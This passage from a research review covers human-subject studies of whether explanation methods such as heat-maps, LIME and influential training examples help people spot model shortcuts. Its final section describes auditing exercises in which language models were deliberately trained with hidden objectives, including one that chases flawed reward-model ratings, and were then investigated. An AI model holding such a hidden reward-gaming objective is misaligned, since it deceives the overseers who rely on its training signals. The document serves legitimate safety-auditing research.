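The workers paid attention to the highlights even when these were of little use. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions changed a word in the top fifth of the highlights, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. Yet LIME gave no benefit in either phase, despite its good results on planted shortcuts. The results may differ because fake hotel reviews contain many weak clues, while a planted token can decide the label by itself.

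The word list also had the advantage of summarising thousands of reviews, whereas workers with integrated gradients had to find patterns in 20 heat-maps. Arora and colleagues did not test a list made by pooling integrated gradients over the same reviews, so it isn't clear whether the linear model or the pooling helped. Either way, the result favours showing people a ranked list of suspicious words, as TFA does with its token counts, rather than having them remember individual heat-maps.

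### Judging whether a model is ready to sell

People may notice a fault in a heat-map and still accept the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had experience with machine learning. They saw photographs, predicted breeds and heat-maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how ready each model was for customers.

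One model was normal, and another had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles. In three other conditions, the model had a randomised last layer, had been trained on random labels, or was tested on breeds that were not in its training data. Participants readily rejected the models in these three conditions, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds tested the heat-maps better, because its predictions were presumably correct on pictures with the expected backgrounds.

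The researchers also compared heat-maps with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background, using a smaller network that told birds from dogs by their backgrounds:

| Method | Similarity to the ideal map | Mean rating, normal model | Mean rating, background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

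Integrated gradients had the best automatic similarity score of the three methods, but participants who saw its heat-maps rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one. With the other two methods, participants rated the faulty model clearly lower. The similarity scores came from a different network, so the comparison is indirect, but it is still a reason not to choose a method for human use by its similarity score.

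With every method, most participants said the background model's heat-maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The study had no group without heat-maps; Adebayo and colleagues included one in their 2022 study of planted signals. The participants also knew enough about dogs to spot wrong labels, so they might have relied more on the heat-maps in an unfamiliar task.

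### Feedback on influential examples

Influential examples may be more useful when a person only has to judge whether they are relevant. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, used such judgements to repair a BERT model that relied on word overlap in natural language inference. They chose five validation examples, retrieved 10 or 20 influential training examples for each, and asked a user to rate from 1 to 5 whether each training example had the same kind of shortcut as its validation example.

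The procedure then made ten altered copies of a training example for each point in its rating, so a rating of 3 gave 30 copies. It altered the text by replacing words with synonyms or by translating it into another language and back. The researchers then trained the model further on these copies. The table gives the model's accuracy on HANS pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis, with 20 influential examples per validation example. Guessing would score 50%.

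| Validation examples and ratings | Word overlap | Unbroken sequence | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Random examples, no ratings | 2.4% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| Random examples, ratings | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
| Hand-picked examples, no ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Hand-picked examples, ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

The ratings made a large difference only when the researchers picked validation examples that contained a known shortcut. Zylberajch and colleagues suggest that when validation examples were chosen at random, the influential training examples were too hard to compare. The full procedure also lowered accuracy on pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis, for instance from 99.6% to 92.7% for word overlap.

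All the ratings came from one expert user, so the study shows that the procedure can work but not how well other people would do. Ratings below 5 also reduce the number of copies, which could have contributed to the improvement whatever the expert's judgement. A run with the same ratings in shuffled order would have tested this. The expert was looking for known kinds of shortcut, so the experiment is more about repairing a fault than finding one.

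A much larger study suggests that people can give good feedback when the right answer is easy to recognise. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues asked 713 people in two experiments to correct boxes that a fictitious classifier had supposedly drawn around blurred faces. The corrections were generally accurate, and the order in which good and bad boxes appeared had little effect. Faces are easy to recognise, but someone searching for an artefact may not know which word a classifier should ignore.

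### Does a more accurate explanation help more?

Automatic tests usually rely on the assumption that people benefit from more accurate attributions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a preregistered study with 200 participants. A simulated AI classified line graphs by a feature in one region, and the highlights used to explain its decisions overlapped that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

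Participants did worse with 70% overlap than with 100%, but no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants performed well above chance. A small improvement in an automatic score may therefore make no practical difference to users, though errors could begin to matter at a quite different point for text.

Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. This matters for artefact searches, because someone has to identify the pattern before they can remove it from the data. Participants' own ratings were also unreliable, as they correlated with success only when the highlights were fully correct. *CafGa* asks people which attribution they find most helpful, and interviewees in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution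 Explanations* (2023) were generally positive about tracing predictions to training data. Neither kind of evidence shows that the explanations help anyone find a fault.

Results with images also differ from those with text. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that heat-maps were no better than the nearest training images at helping people classify photographs. Automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together. In the study of nine students, whole training examples were far less useful than token scores. People can compare photographs much faster than they can read film reviews, and the students also had to name a pattern instead of classifying one item.

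People can also misread text heat-maps when the scores are correct. According to *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), superficial features such as a word's length can distort how important its highlight seems, as can the highlights on neighbouring words. A short token such as "8" could therefore attract less attention than its score warrants.

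More recent studies of text have produced little evidence of a benefit. In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues gave 95 people either rewritten examples or descriptions of stylistic features to help them identify authors, and neither improved overall accuracy. A language-model pipeline generated these explanations, so the result is weak evidence about integrated gradients. *XAM* (2025) tested explanations of an authorship model with only three participants, and it was inconclusive on whether they could recognise the model's mistakes. Neither study asked people to find an unknown artefact, and no larger study seems to have repeated the TFA experiment with a control group.

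### Searching for hidden faults in language models

People can find some planted faults in language models by combining several kinds of evidence. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a 2025 exercise at the AI company Anthropic. One team secretly trained a model to do whatever it expected reward models to rate highly, even when the ratings were flawed. Reward models are the systems that score answers during training. Four other teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. They analysed training data, questioned the model and examined its internal features with sparse autoencoders. The exercise supports looking at the training data as well as the model, but it did not test attribution scores.

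In Anthropic's *AuditBench*, AI agents replace the human investigators. The benchmark contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and compares 13 sets of tools. Tools that revealed accurate evidence often did not improve the agents' results, because the agents used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. The students who received influential reviews may have had a similar problem, since the artefact could be present in those reviews without being noticeable.

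Some researchers also evaluate explanations with language models in place of human participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model had to predict another model's answers to altered questions. Among explanations that put attributions into words, naming the most influential sentence helped more than adding individual tokens. But such simulators can bypass the explanations, according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). A language model may predict the answer from its own knowledge of the question, so its success does not show that a person would learn anything from the attribution.
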